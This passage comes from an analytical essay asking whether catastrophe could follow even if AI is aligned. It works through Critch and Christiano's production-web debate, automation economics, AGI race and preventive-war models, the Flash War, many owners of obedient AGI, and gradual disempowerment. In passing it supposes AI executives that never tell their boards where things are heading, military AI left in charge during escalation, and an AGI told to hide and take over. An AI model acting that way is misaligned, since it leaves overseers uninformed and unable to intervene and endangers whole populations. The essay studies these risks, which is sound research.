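Christiano accepts that companies can win markets by automating but doesn't think this hurts anyone's shareholders, because a company aligned with its owners would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they do. Another reader thought Critch had exaggerated the competitive pressure, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. That might delay the process by years, but it doesn't change the outcome. Mainstream economists take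 the premise of widespread automation seriously. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade.

Christiano asks why a company couldn't gather resources at full speed and still let its owners decide how to use them. A shareholder who wants to spend the dividends on a school doesn't need to approve every purchase of steel. Checking a fast company's operations may be ruinously slow, but asking its owners how to use the profits takes very little time. If he's right, competition could pressure owners to stop supervising an aligned company without pressuring the company to stop benefiting them.

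Christiano grants that aligned systems don't automatically bargain well, so company boards may never agree to slow down (Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle). But a company can benefit its shareholders while it keeps competing, and Christiano says the main mystery of Critch's story is why shareholders do so badly when the systems are supposed to work for them.

Somebody in the story is still building factories and supplying electricity. Christiano would expect aligned systems to put just as much effort into securing food or oxygen if either were running desperately short. This is convincing for food and drinking water, at least for people who can pay, because a company can sell them. It's less convincing for air, since nobody can buy a private supply of clean air.

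Suppose a thousand companies can each switch to a dirtier process. Switching earns a company's owners an extra $1 million a year and does $2 million of damage to the air, spread evenly over the owners of all thousand companies. Each company's owners bear only $2,000 of the damage from their own company's switch, so they gain a net $998,000 from it. But if every company switches, each group of owners gains $1 million and suffers $2 million of damage. An honest executive would explain all this to its board, and the board might still tell it to switch, because holding back would prevent only a thousandth of the total damage.

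No system in this example is misaligned and nobody wants to hurt anyone, but the result is a catastrophe if the damage is large enough. Regulation is the usual remedy, though it could fail if countries compete by loosening their rules, as in Critch's version. The example also depends on who owns the companies. If the same people held equal stakes in all thousand, they would lose $1 million overall each time a company switched, so they would tell every executive not to.

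### The subculture that others must copy

Critch answered Christiano with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business than about those values. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on a response. The subculture's automated companies make A more productive, until A begins to dominate B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. Critch says explicitly that the AI in this story is aligned with the subculture's members, who don't care whether humanity survives.

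Christiano asked why loving power for its own sake would give the subculture an advantage, since people who want human flourishing can also invest money now to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to invest in the subculture or copy it. The subculture's members then become more numerous, and they cooperate easily because they share simple values. Critch borrowed the point about cooperation from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with uniform values might outcompete mixed ones.

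But B would copy the subculture only if the subculture were already ahead, which is what Critch was supposed to explain. Christiano asked for a concrete case, such as why the American and Chinese widget industries would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit America. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That's possible, but companies that care about people could make the same deal, so it gives the subculture no advantage.

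The discussion ended without a mechanism that satisfied Christiano. By 2024 Critch was giving more weight to people who accept the outcome. He expected 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, for reasons including selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity and a belief that AI is our rightful successor. He gave about a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over the Earth and dies out in this way, a personal forecast based partly on conversations with colleagues in AI. In the residual-risk test, removing misuse in the narrow sense would exclude the people who want humanity gone, but not those who are selfish or short-sighted.

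### Saving 95% when everyone else saves 99%

Critch fears that people who use resources only to acquire more will tend to beat people who want something else, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that the acquirers would win very slowly. If others save 99% of what they have and you save only 95%, he said, your share of the world will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

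The exact figure depends on how saving affects growth. Suppose first that wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, and that you're too small a part of the economy to affect the total. When everyone else's wealth has multiplied by 10,000, yours has multiplied by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so your share is 0.69 of what it was.

If capital doubles each round and people then consume part of it, others multiply their wealth by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round and you multiply yours by 1.90. After about 13.5 rounds, the economy has grown 10,000-fold and your share has fallen to (1.90/1.98)^13.5, or about 0.57, of its original size. This is closer to Christiano's "about half".

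The result is very different if you save only 50%.

| Your saving rate | How wealth grows | Your share, compared with the start | Your wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | In proportion to saving | 0.69 | About 6,900 times |
| 95% | Doubles, then you consume | 0.57 | About 5,700 times |
| 50% | In proportion to saving | 0.01 | About 105 times |
| 50% | Doubles, then you consume | 0.0001 | Unchanged |

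Christiano's reply works only if meeting human needs takes few resources. He thinks it does, and Critch agrees that supporting humans takes very few in the long run. But Critch thinks ignoring human values could confer more than a tiny advantage early in the transition. "Slowly" is also relative to economic growth, not calendar time. An economy growing 3% a year needs more than 300 years to grow 10,000-fold, but if capital nearly doubled every year, it would take less than 14.

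Assuming a constant saving rate is also too pessimistic in one respect, because what people need to stay alive doesn't have to grow with their wealth. Suppose you and your rivals start with equal capital, which doubles each round. They consume nothing, while your needs cost a fixed amount each round, equal to a tenth of your starting capital. You have 1.9 times your starting capital after one round, then 3.7, then 7.3. Your wealth falls towards 90% of theirs, but never below that.

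If your needs cost exactly as much as your starting capital, though, your capital never grows. If they cost 10% more, you run out in the fourth round. The same grocery bill could be trivial for one person and fatal for another, depending on what each owned at the start. If the price of food or land rises along with the economy, needs are no longer a fixed cost, and even a wealthy person's share keeps shrinking.

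Christiano also pointed to an argument about two civilisations that race to settle other galaxies. One wants to fill them with happy people, while the other wants only to expand. The first can expand nearly as fast if it waits to create those people until its probes have moved on, since carrying the instructions for doing so might slow the probes by only about one part in a trillion. People on Earth can't postpone their needs in the same way, because they have to eat while they compete.

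Companies can also compete on price, not just by saving. If two power companies sell identical electricity and one spends 4% more to keep a river clean, it may lose nearly all its customers, not just 4% of them. Its owners could instead run the cheaper plant and spend their dividends on cleaning the river afterwards, separating earning from spending as Christiano recommends. But this helps only if money can repair the damage, and it may not be able to repair an atmosphere that people can no longer breathe.

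### Who would own the machines?

Recent economic work on full automation supplies some of the mechanisms missing from the argument between Critch and Christiano, though it doesn't settle it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the fact that labour and capital have so far needed each other. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, this check on inequality disappears. Nearly everything then ends up with those who were richest at the start, save the most and invest for long-run growth.

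This is the kind of selection effect Critch was looking for, and it doesn't require production-minded companies to conspire. Patel took the idea further when he interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026. He argued that even without catastrophic misalignment, selection would favour companies and people that want to grow. Imas replied that people usually reach a point where they have enough, and that rich industrialists have tended to spend their fortunes on things like libraries. Patel said this was because they die. Trammell said that people with an unlimited appetite for wealth have always existed, but that their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas granted that if wealth became concentrated enough, a few such people might be enough.

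None of this shows that caring about people is a disadvantage in itself. A patient philanthropist can save as much as a patient miser and end up just as rich, as Christiano would expect. The losers are people who can't afford to save. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth. In the example with fixed needs, these people run out of money in the first round unless they have another source of income.

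Such people might get that income from taxes. Christiano noted that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. The amount needed could also be a tiny share of the economy, since 0.1% of an economy 10,000 times today's size is ten times what the world produces now.

But Trammell and Patel give reasons to think that capital would be hard to tax. Suppose one of two countries raises its tax and an investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes a year at most. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they can go almost anywhere. The country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then it could ignore anyone who tried to punish it. Critch describes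 a similar scenario, in which countries compete for automated companies. Trammell and Patel hope, without much confidence, that AI will make it easier for countries to agree on a common tax.

A production web also needs funding to expand. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when automation can finance itself. Its model includes artificial labour, which works as people do but can be bought and accumulated like machinery. At first, automation may depend partly on workers' savings, so it can reduce its own funding by cutting wages too fast. "Breakaway" comes when the savings from capital and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation requires.

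They show that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output. Suppose an economy earns 100, and 40 of that goes to the owners of capital and artificial labour. The owners save half, or 20, but the next stage of automation costs 25, so workers' savings have to cover the other 5. Automation then advances, and total income falls to 98 while the owners' income rises to 58. They still save half, which is now 29. If the next stage costs 27, they can pay for it without workers' savings.

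Breakaway removes one thing that might have stopped the process, but it doesn't mean that workers starve. In the model, adding artificial labour reduces total labour income if it substitutes closely for human labour, and raises total labour income otherwise. Edhan and Hellman treat the finances of automation separately from workers' incomes, so their model could be compatible with either Critch's ending or a pleasant one.

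The economist Anton Korinek comes closer to Critch's premise about resources. He treats humans and intelligent machines as two kinds of agent that both consume scarce resources, such as food for humans and electricity for machines. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business, he describes work with Joseph Stiglitz in which superintelligent machines, or rich humans who have enhanced themselves, command a growing share of those resources and push most people below subsistence. The enhanced humans are the relevant case for the test because they could do this just by outbidding everyone else, without any misaligned machine.

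Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, plots the combinations of human and machine populations that an economy can sustain. In this framework, machines compete with humans for resources only when they aren't very productive. More productive machines help to support humans. Trammell and Patel say that natural resources receive only about 5% of world income today, and they think this share could stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% only if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Someone with no capital would then find it very hard to pay for land.

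### Which version survives the test?

On the weak reading of alignment, most of Critch's story could happen as he tells it. Each AI executive follows its instructions without mentioning where things are heading, and the boards find out too late.

The standard reading rules out the story as written, because the directors would know whether their company was serving them and could take back control. Christiano's objections are then convincing about shareholders, who can keep benefiting from a fully automated company. They are less convincing where production destroys something everyone shares, because fully informed owners may still decide that holding back alone is pointless. They also offer little reassurance about people who own nothing, since an AI executive can serve its shareholders perfectly while everyone else is priced out of food and land. Those people's ability to get what they need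 through politics would depend on how much influence they keep once nobody needs their work.

Competition between companies can be a source of risk, but in a more limited way than the Production Web suggests. Either it must ruin something that money can't replace, or a great many people must have no property and no support from owners or governments. The second case becomes less likely as keeping people alive gets cheaper, because a very small tax or a few generous owners would be enough to support them.

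On the strong reading, neither case should arise unless the systems make a mistake, for example by failing to notice that a new industrial chemical is poisoning the sea. Ruling out misuse in the broad sense would exclude owners who know their own company puts others in grave danger. It might not exclude a thousand owners who each do a thousandth of the damage, for the same reason it was hard to say whether Grace's businessman Bob was a misuser.

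Christiano thought that if competition caused harm, the most obvious ways would be a scramble for space resources that nobody securely owns, or a war between blocs that save at different rates. A bloc that is slowly falling behind has a reason to fight before the gap widens.

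## Could states with aligned AI still race or fight to disaster?

States compete as companies do, but they can also go to war, and no higher authority can make them keep their agreements. Much of the worry concerns a race to AGI, in which each government cuts corners on safety for fear that another will get there first. In most formal models of such a race, though, the disaster is an unsafe AI system, so almost nothing in them could go wrong if AI were aligned.

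### Race models without the unsafe system

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

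Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the teams' safety level and e is their enmity. But with n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would take every precaution.

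Knowledge makes things worse in this model. For two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if everyone knows everything. (*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less.)

The residual-risk test sets s to 1, regardless of what the teams would have chosen. The chance of disaster is then zero for any number of teams, any level of enmity and any state of knowledge.

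The same thing happens in a more recent model, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), in which two states can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and earns its owner a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D, including the one that held back. Since a state can't escape D by letting its rival go first, D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. If the winner takes everything, a state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

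With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.9, states rush to deploy any AGI worth more than 11, though it would have to be worth 122 to justify the danger. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 233 but leaves the first unchanged. If π = 1, both thresholds equal I, and the suicide region disappears along with what Tan calls the saviour premium, the extra reason to hurry that a state has if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's.

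Other models have a similar structure. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states trade safety against performance, and the disaster comes from the technology. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster and bear the risk themselves. These models are good evidence that competition is a risk factor, because it makes unsafe systems more likely, but they give little reason to think it is also a source of risk.

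Skipped precautions could still matter a little, since an aligned system can make mistakes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the Armstrong model can cover more general disasters. If a government rushed out an aligned AI whose untested crop designs failed worldwide, the race would have caused that catastrophe without any misalignment.

Removing misalignment may also make states race harder. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can stably hold back if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first. Without misalignment, that harm is zero and only the advantage remains.

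More importantly, the race models end when one side wins. Tan assumes that the first state with AGI could end the other's sovereignty. A government that expects this may start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, even if that AGI would be aligned. Even without such a war or any misaligned system, AI may make nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, or automated forces may escalate a crisis faster than anyone can stop it.

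### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it's puzzling that rational states ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon made this puzzle precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute some territory, one of them would win a war with 60% probability, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the territory's value. The stronger state can expect a war to yield 50% of that value, and the weaker state 30%. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting.

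Fearon explains how states can miss such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff. They may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Or they may want something that can't be divided, though Fearon thought this less important because one side can usually compensate the other.

Intent alignment doesn't remove any of these obstacles. An aligned AI tells its own government the truth, but it may well bluff other governments on its behalf. AI-assisted intelligence might reduce what states can hide from each other. In Fearon's framework that should make war less likely, but in the Armstrong model knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Commitment is the obstacle most specific to AI, because a new technology can shift power between states very quickly.

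### The state that expects to fall behind

Suppose one state is ahead now, but its rival will soon have much better AI. In each period, the two states have a pie worth 1 to divide. A war now would give the leading state 0.4 of the pie in every period. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie now and 0.2 in every later period, because by then its rival will be strong enough to insist on the rest.

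The declining state's discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to it today. War is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) to that state, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2δ/(1 − δ). War is better if 0.4 is greater than 1 − 0.8δ, that is, if δ exceeds 0.75. At δ = 0.9, for example, war is worth 4 and peace at most 2.8.

The rival would like to avoid this war. It can offer everything it has today and promise to be generous later. At δ = 0.9, a later share of one third would be enough to keep the peace. But once the rival is strong, it will do better by breaking the promise. Both sides know this beforehand, and an honest AI adviser to either would confirm it.

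The result depends heavily on how much the declining state expects to lose.

| Its share after the shift, if it keeps the peace | It prefers war if its discount factor exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 or more | It never prefers war |

The speed of the shift also matters. A state that discounts the future by 5% a year has a discount factor of 0.95 if the shift takes one year and about 0.60 if it takes ten. If its later share is 0.2, it would fight over the one-year shift but accept the ten-year one.

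How much a state would really lose depends on whether AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough. AI may improve in many small steps, so a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. Rivals could also steal the model. They note that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only the top level would keep out the most capable states. If they're right, the loser's share might realistically fall in the lower rows of the table. But a government will act on what it believes about AGI, so it could start a preventive war over an advantage its rival would never have gained.

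Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention sabotage and missile strikes on data centres as reasons why the state leading the AI race might not stay ahead. A critic could say that these strikes also add to the risk of disaster, since they are acts of war between states that may have nuclear weapons.

A limited strike can lead to a catastrophe even if nobody wants one. Suppose that destroying the rival's data centres would secure the declining state half the pie in every period, but with a 20% chance of a nuclear war that leaves it with nothing. Its expected share is 0.4, as in the example above, so a patient government would accept that risk. If its leaders thought nuclear war much worse than getting nothing, and valued it at −1 per period, the expected payoff would drop to 0.2 and they would never attack. The danger comes mainly from leaders who think submitting to a rival is nearly as bad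 as nuclear war, or who greatly underestimate the chance of escalation.

### Could AI make the promise credible?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if the state pulling ahead can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. AI might provide new ways to make such promises. For instance, a state could build its most powerful systems to refuse any order to break a treaty, and let its rival inspect them.

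Ordinary alignment isn't enough to make a state's promise to keep a treaty binding, and it may even get in the way. As alignment is usually understood, an aligned AI returns control to its principal when asked, so if next year's government wants to break the treaty, the AI will hand control to it. To make the promise binding, the state must knowingly give up some of this control, and its rival must be able to verify that it has done so. But an inspection might reveal how to copy or sabotage the system, which would give the state a reason to refuse it.

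Sharing the gains from AGI runs into the same difficulty. In Tan's model, nobody has a reason to hurry if the loser receives half the prize. But a treaty to share the profits afterwards relies on the winner keeping its promise, and by then the winner may be too powerful to punish. Tan also suggests that whoever deploys AGI should first deposit collateral with an independent custodian and forfeit it if the system lacks a safety certificate. States could perhaps use similar deposits to back promises about power, but they would need a custodian that even the winner couldn't rob, or joint control over the computers that run the AGI.

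Jesse Clifton, who works on conflict between AI systems, has suggested conditional commitments. An AI system could commit in advance to agree with its future bargaining partners on a picture of the world, and then to divide the gains by an accepted rule. Clifton concedes that the details aren't clear. A system that can commit to a fair bargain may also be able to commit to a threat, which might make a war harder to stop.

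### Missiles that can no longer hide

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back normally survives. If p is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, the prize needed to justify striking is (I + (1 − p)D)/p. The same formula gives the prize needed to justify deploying AGI, but there p measures how safe the AI is.

Better alignment doesn't lower p, the chance that a first strike succeeds, and better AI may raise it. With I = 10 and D = 1,000 again, the prize must be worth 9,100 to justify a strike if p is 10%, but only 122 if p is 90% and about 20 if p is 99%.

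Even this calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its enemy will strike first, waiting has an expected loss of 100. Subtracting this from the expected loss from striking reduces the prize needed to justify a strike from 122 to 11 when p is 90%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

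Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways in which AI could bring this about. AI-based intelligence could locate warheads and submarines, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack missiles and command centres very quickly. They could also do so much damage, without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, that the victim feels it has to threaten a wider war. A state may also go on hair-trigger alert because it believes an enemy can find its missiles, even if it is wrong.

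A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, though. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to kill millions of people. The chances might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensing could reveal the whole fleet, but a cautious government would want to be very sure it had such a breakthrough before relying on it.

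States can respond by building more submarines, decoys or mobile launchers, perhaps with AI's help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a race would leave too little time for this. AI could even make nuclear war less likely if it turned out to be better at hiding weapons and interpreting warnings than at finding targets.

### The Flash War

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a military counterpart to the Production Web story, called the Flash War. Two countries each build AI systems to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with full force. In the other, people read the systems' output but have public instructions to retaliate if an attack appears to be under way. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

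Critch grants that we could call this an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a false alarm is deadly only because each country has threatened to annihilate the other, so he counts the threats as an essential cause too. He adds that a slow war leaves more time for someone to make peace, though a long war between robot armies could still kill everyone gradually.

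The malfunction is an error, not misalignment or misuse, so the Flash War scenario still applies in a world without either. Its second version depends on people following their instructions, which they don't always do. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. As Rodriguez recounts, protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report it to his superiors as an attack. He instead correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

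Reliable AI could reduce false alarms and still raise the risk of war if it replaces people like Petrov. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1% chance of starting a war. The annual risk is 0.1%. Now suppose an AI system reduces false alarms to one a century, but acts so fast that there is almost no time to check them, and each has a 50% chance of starting a war. The annual risk rises to 0.5%.

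The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this kind of escalation to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% within minutes, partly because trading algorithms behaved unexpectedly. It warns that keeping a person in the loop may only delay escalation if nothing can stop the machines on all sides at once. A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but countries at war have no equivalent. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons whom Rodriguez quotes, asks how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

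### Would capable systems see it coming?

Clifton proposed a version of the Flash War that doesn't begin with a faulty alarm. Two governments hand most of their military decisions to mostly aligned AI systems, mistakenly believing that the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their governments about them, and sincerely argue that they are the best strategy. When something sets the commitments off, either the war moves too fast for the governments to intervene or they decide that it's safest to leave the AI in charge. At every step, people and AI systems do what they think is best for their own side.

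Of the military cases, this one was most clearly designed to pass the test. Its AI systems are slightly misaligned, but the story would end the same way if they were perfectly aligned and still had poor judgement about bargaining. They are also honest with their governments, so the story meets the standard reading as well as the weak one.

Carl Shulman, who also worked on the 2013 race model, replied that he found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI is powerful enough for governments to let it launch nuclear weapons, he would expect it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but on average this shouldn't be a surprise. A well-calibrated system that estimated a 1% annual chance of such a war would report to its government a chance of about 39% over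 fifty years.

Clifton was less sure that leaders would choose well. They might see that a system outperforms people in many fields and wrongly infer that it must also be better at managing a nuclear crisis. Competition might push them to deploy it before anyone had checked. States have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Leaders may be able to judge their systems correctly only if researchers have already worked out how to test AI systems in conflicts with each other.

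Shulman's objection greatly weakens the version in which nobody foresees the disaster. Skill in other fields is some evidence of skill in this one, and a system can notice that two automatic threats of annihilation are dangerous without being a brilliant negotiator. But a forecast doesn't remove the reasons for the threats. A government might hear about the 39% and still keep its threat because it fears being defenceless without it. Shulman himself thought it unlikely but quite possible that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers.

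### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing harms even the winner, which would give well-informed governments a selfish reason to stop. They represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. After adding up the dangers of racing, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

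By itself this change isn't enough, because 1 is still better than 0 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that each state can influence what the other does, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. To see how much influence is needed, let q be the chance that your rival ends up making the same choice as you. Holding back is worth 3q, and racing is worth q + 4(1 − q), so you should hold back if q exceeds two thirds. With the original payoff of 2 for a mutual race, q would have to exceed 80%. (They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, which mainly serve to rank the outcomes.)

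Part of their case does not apply under the residual-risk test. They argue that safety research depends on being able to slow down when a system turns out to be unsafe, and that a race takes this ability away. That matters much less if every system is aligned. The test also rules out two of the dangers they list, takeover by misaligned AGI and catastrophic misuse. The payoff for a mutual race should therefore go back up somewhat, perhaps to 1.5, and q would then have to exceed about 73%.

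Their argument about preventive war, nuclear instability and slow political institutions remains, as do their doubts about how much the winner would gain. These are still good reasons not to race, but they are weaker than the full argument is in the real world. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, to which Dung contributed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

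I

### Many owners of obedient AGI

Two superpowers might manage to reassure each other, but Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, worries about what happens when many people control aligned AGI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this seems easier than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge like power. If progress is fairly gradual, the first owners may be unable to stop others from building AGI without risking a nuclear war. Self-improving AGIs would then spread, and sooner or later an owner would tell one to hide, build its own factories, develop new weapons and take over.

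Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. He believes we could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments held all the AGIs, much as we have survived with nine nuclear powers. An attack becomes more likely as the number of AGI owners grows. If each owner has an independent 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of an attack within fifty years is 22% with five owners and 99% with a hundred.

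Part of this scenario relies on what Herd calls vicious humans, who attack while better people hope for peace. The test excludes such people, and without them the situation may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, because most owners would rather live in peace than win a war. If peace is worth 10 to each of two owners, a successful surprise attack 9, a simultaneous attack 3, and being attacked while waiting 0, an owner should wait as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 25%.

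But the owners in the imagined world don't know that they are in it. Each may still suspect the others of malice, and a decent owner who puts the probability of malice above 25% attacks. Evidence of peaceful intentions would therefore help, though it would make no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma. Herd hopes that once leaders can talk to a superhuman AGI, they will recognise the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI and share its benefits.

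### Does a defensive first strike count as misuse?

If a state's decision to attack counts as misuse, assuming that no one misuses AI rules out much of the danger by definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war separately from misuse, which they tie to malevolent ends. That fits the narrow reading of misuse, but not perfectly, because a government that bombs a data centre certainly means to destroy it and may mean to kill the engineers inside. In the legal sense, it has a purpose to harm even if it only wants to be safe.

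An attack should count as misuse only if the attacker would still have attacked had it been able to trust its rival's promises. A ruler who wants to conquer the neighbours would attack anyway, so that war is misuse. The declining state in the example would have accepted a guaranteed third of the pie, so its war comes from the commitment problem and should stay in the imagined world. If we counted every deliberate attack as misuse, the test would cover almost no wars except those that begin by mistake, and it would tell us little about conflict between states.

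On the broad reading of misuse, a government that knowingly runs a one-in-five risk of nuclear war is misusing AI if AI plans or carries out the strike. But if it attacks with ordinary bombers and human pilots, it hasn't used AI at all. It goes to war because of its rival's AGI, which the rival may have built only to cure diseases and run an economy. This kind of preventive war could therefore happen in a world with no misaligned AI and no misuse, on either reading of misuse.

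## Could people lose power by delegating to AI that obeys them?

People could slowly lose control of the future, perhaps without noticing, by delegating work and decisions to AI because it handles them better. Eventually, what people want might no longer make much difference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if every AI system follows the goals it was given.

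Kulveit and his co-authors start by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and an institution that neglects them badly enough fails. Kulveit and his co-authors think this second reason explains most of why institutions serve people, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Governments and ideologies have done terrible things, but they always relied on people, so people kept some influence over them, and a system that couldn't meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI that can replace people in nearly every role would remove this limit on how badly institutions can neglect them.

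The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this but disagrees about who would lose power. In rough notes on the paper in 2025, he argued that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge.

### Wages disappear, but profits go to someone

You can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money because somebody pays you to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of that money. They have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want.

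Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed up the replacement of human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but have almost no equivalent costs for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which makes automating it even more attractive.

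The outcome could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, or the industries that keep them alive close for lack of paying customers.

Davidson objects that companies that stop paying wages still have human owners. If AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers should push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, which leaves them little to save, and governments can tax the rest. Like Christiano, he thinks owners can stop supervising their AI and still keep the proceeds, so he sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own property.

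Suppose an economy's total income is 100. Wages make up 60, spread equally over everyone, and the other 40 goes to the tenth of the population that owns all the capital. AI then takes over all the work, and income rises to 1,000. All of it still goes to humans, but only to the capital owners. The other nine-tenths, who used to earn 54 between them, now earn nothing. Davidson's objection is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it doesn't address the claim that most people would lose theirs.

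Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks. Owning a share of the old economy may not bring a share of the new one, as English landowners found when industrial entrepreneurs overtook them. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. One of his co-authors added that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Another reader answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour rich insiders over everyone else but don't favour machines over humans. This answer seems right, and it supports Davidson.

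An AI investment manager that is aligned in the standard sense can't secretly keep its client's money. Under that definition of alignment, the economic step of the argument therefore holds for people who have no capital, but not for people who have plenty.

### Who decides what people want?

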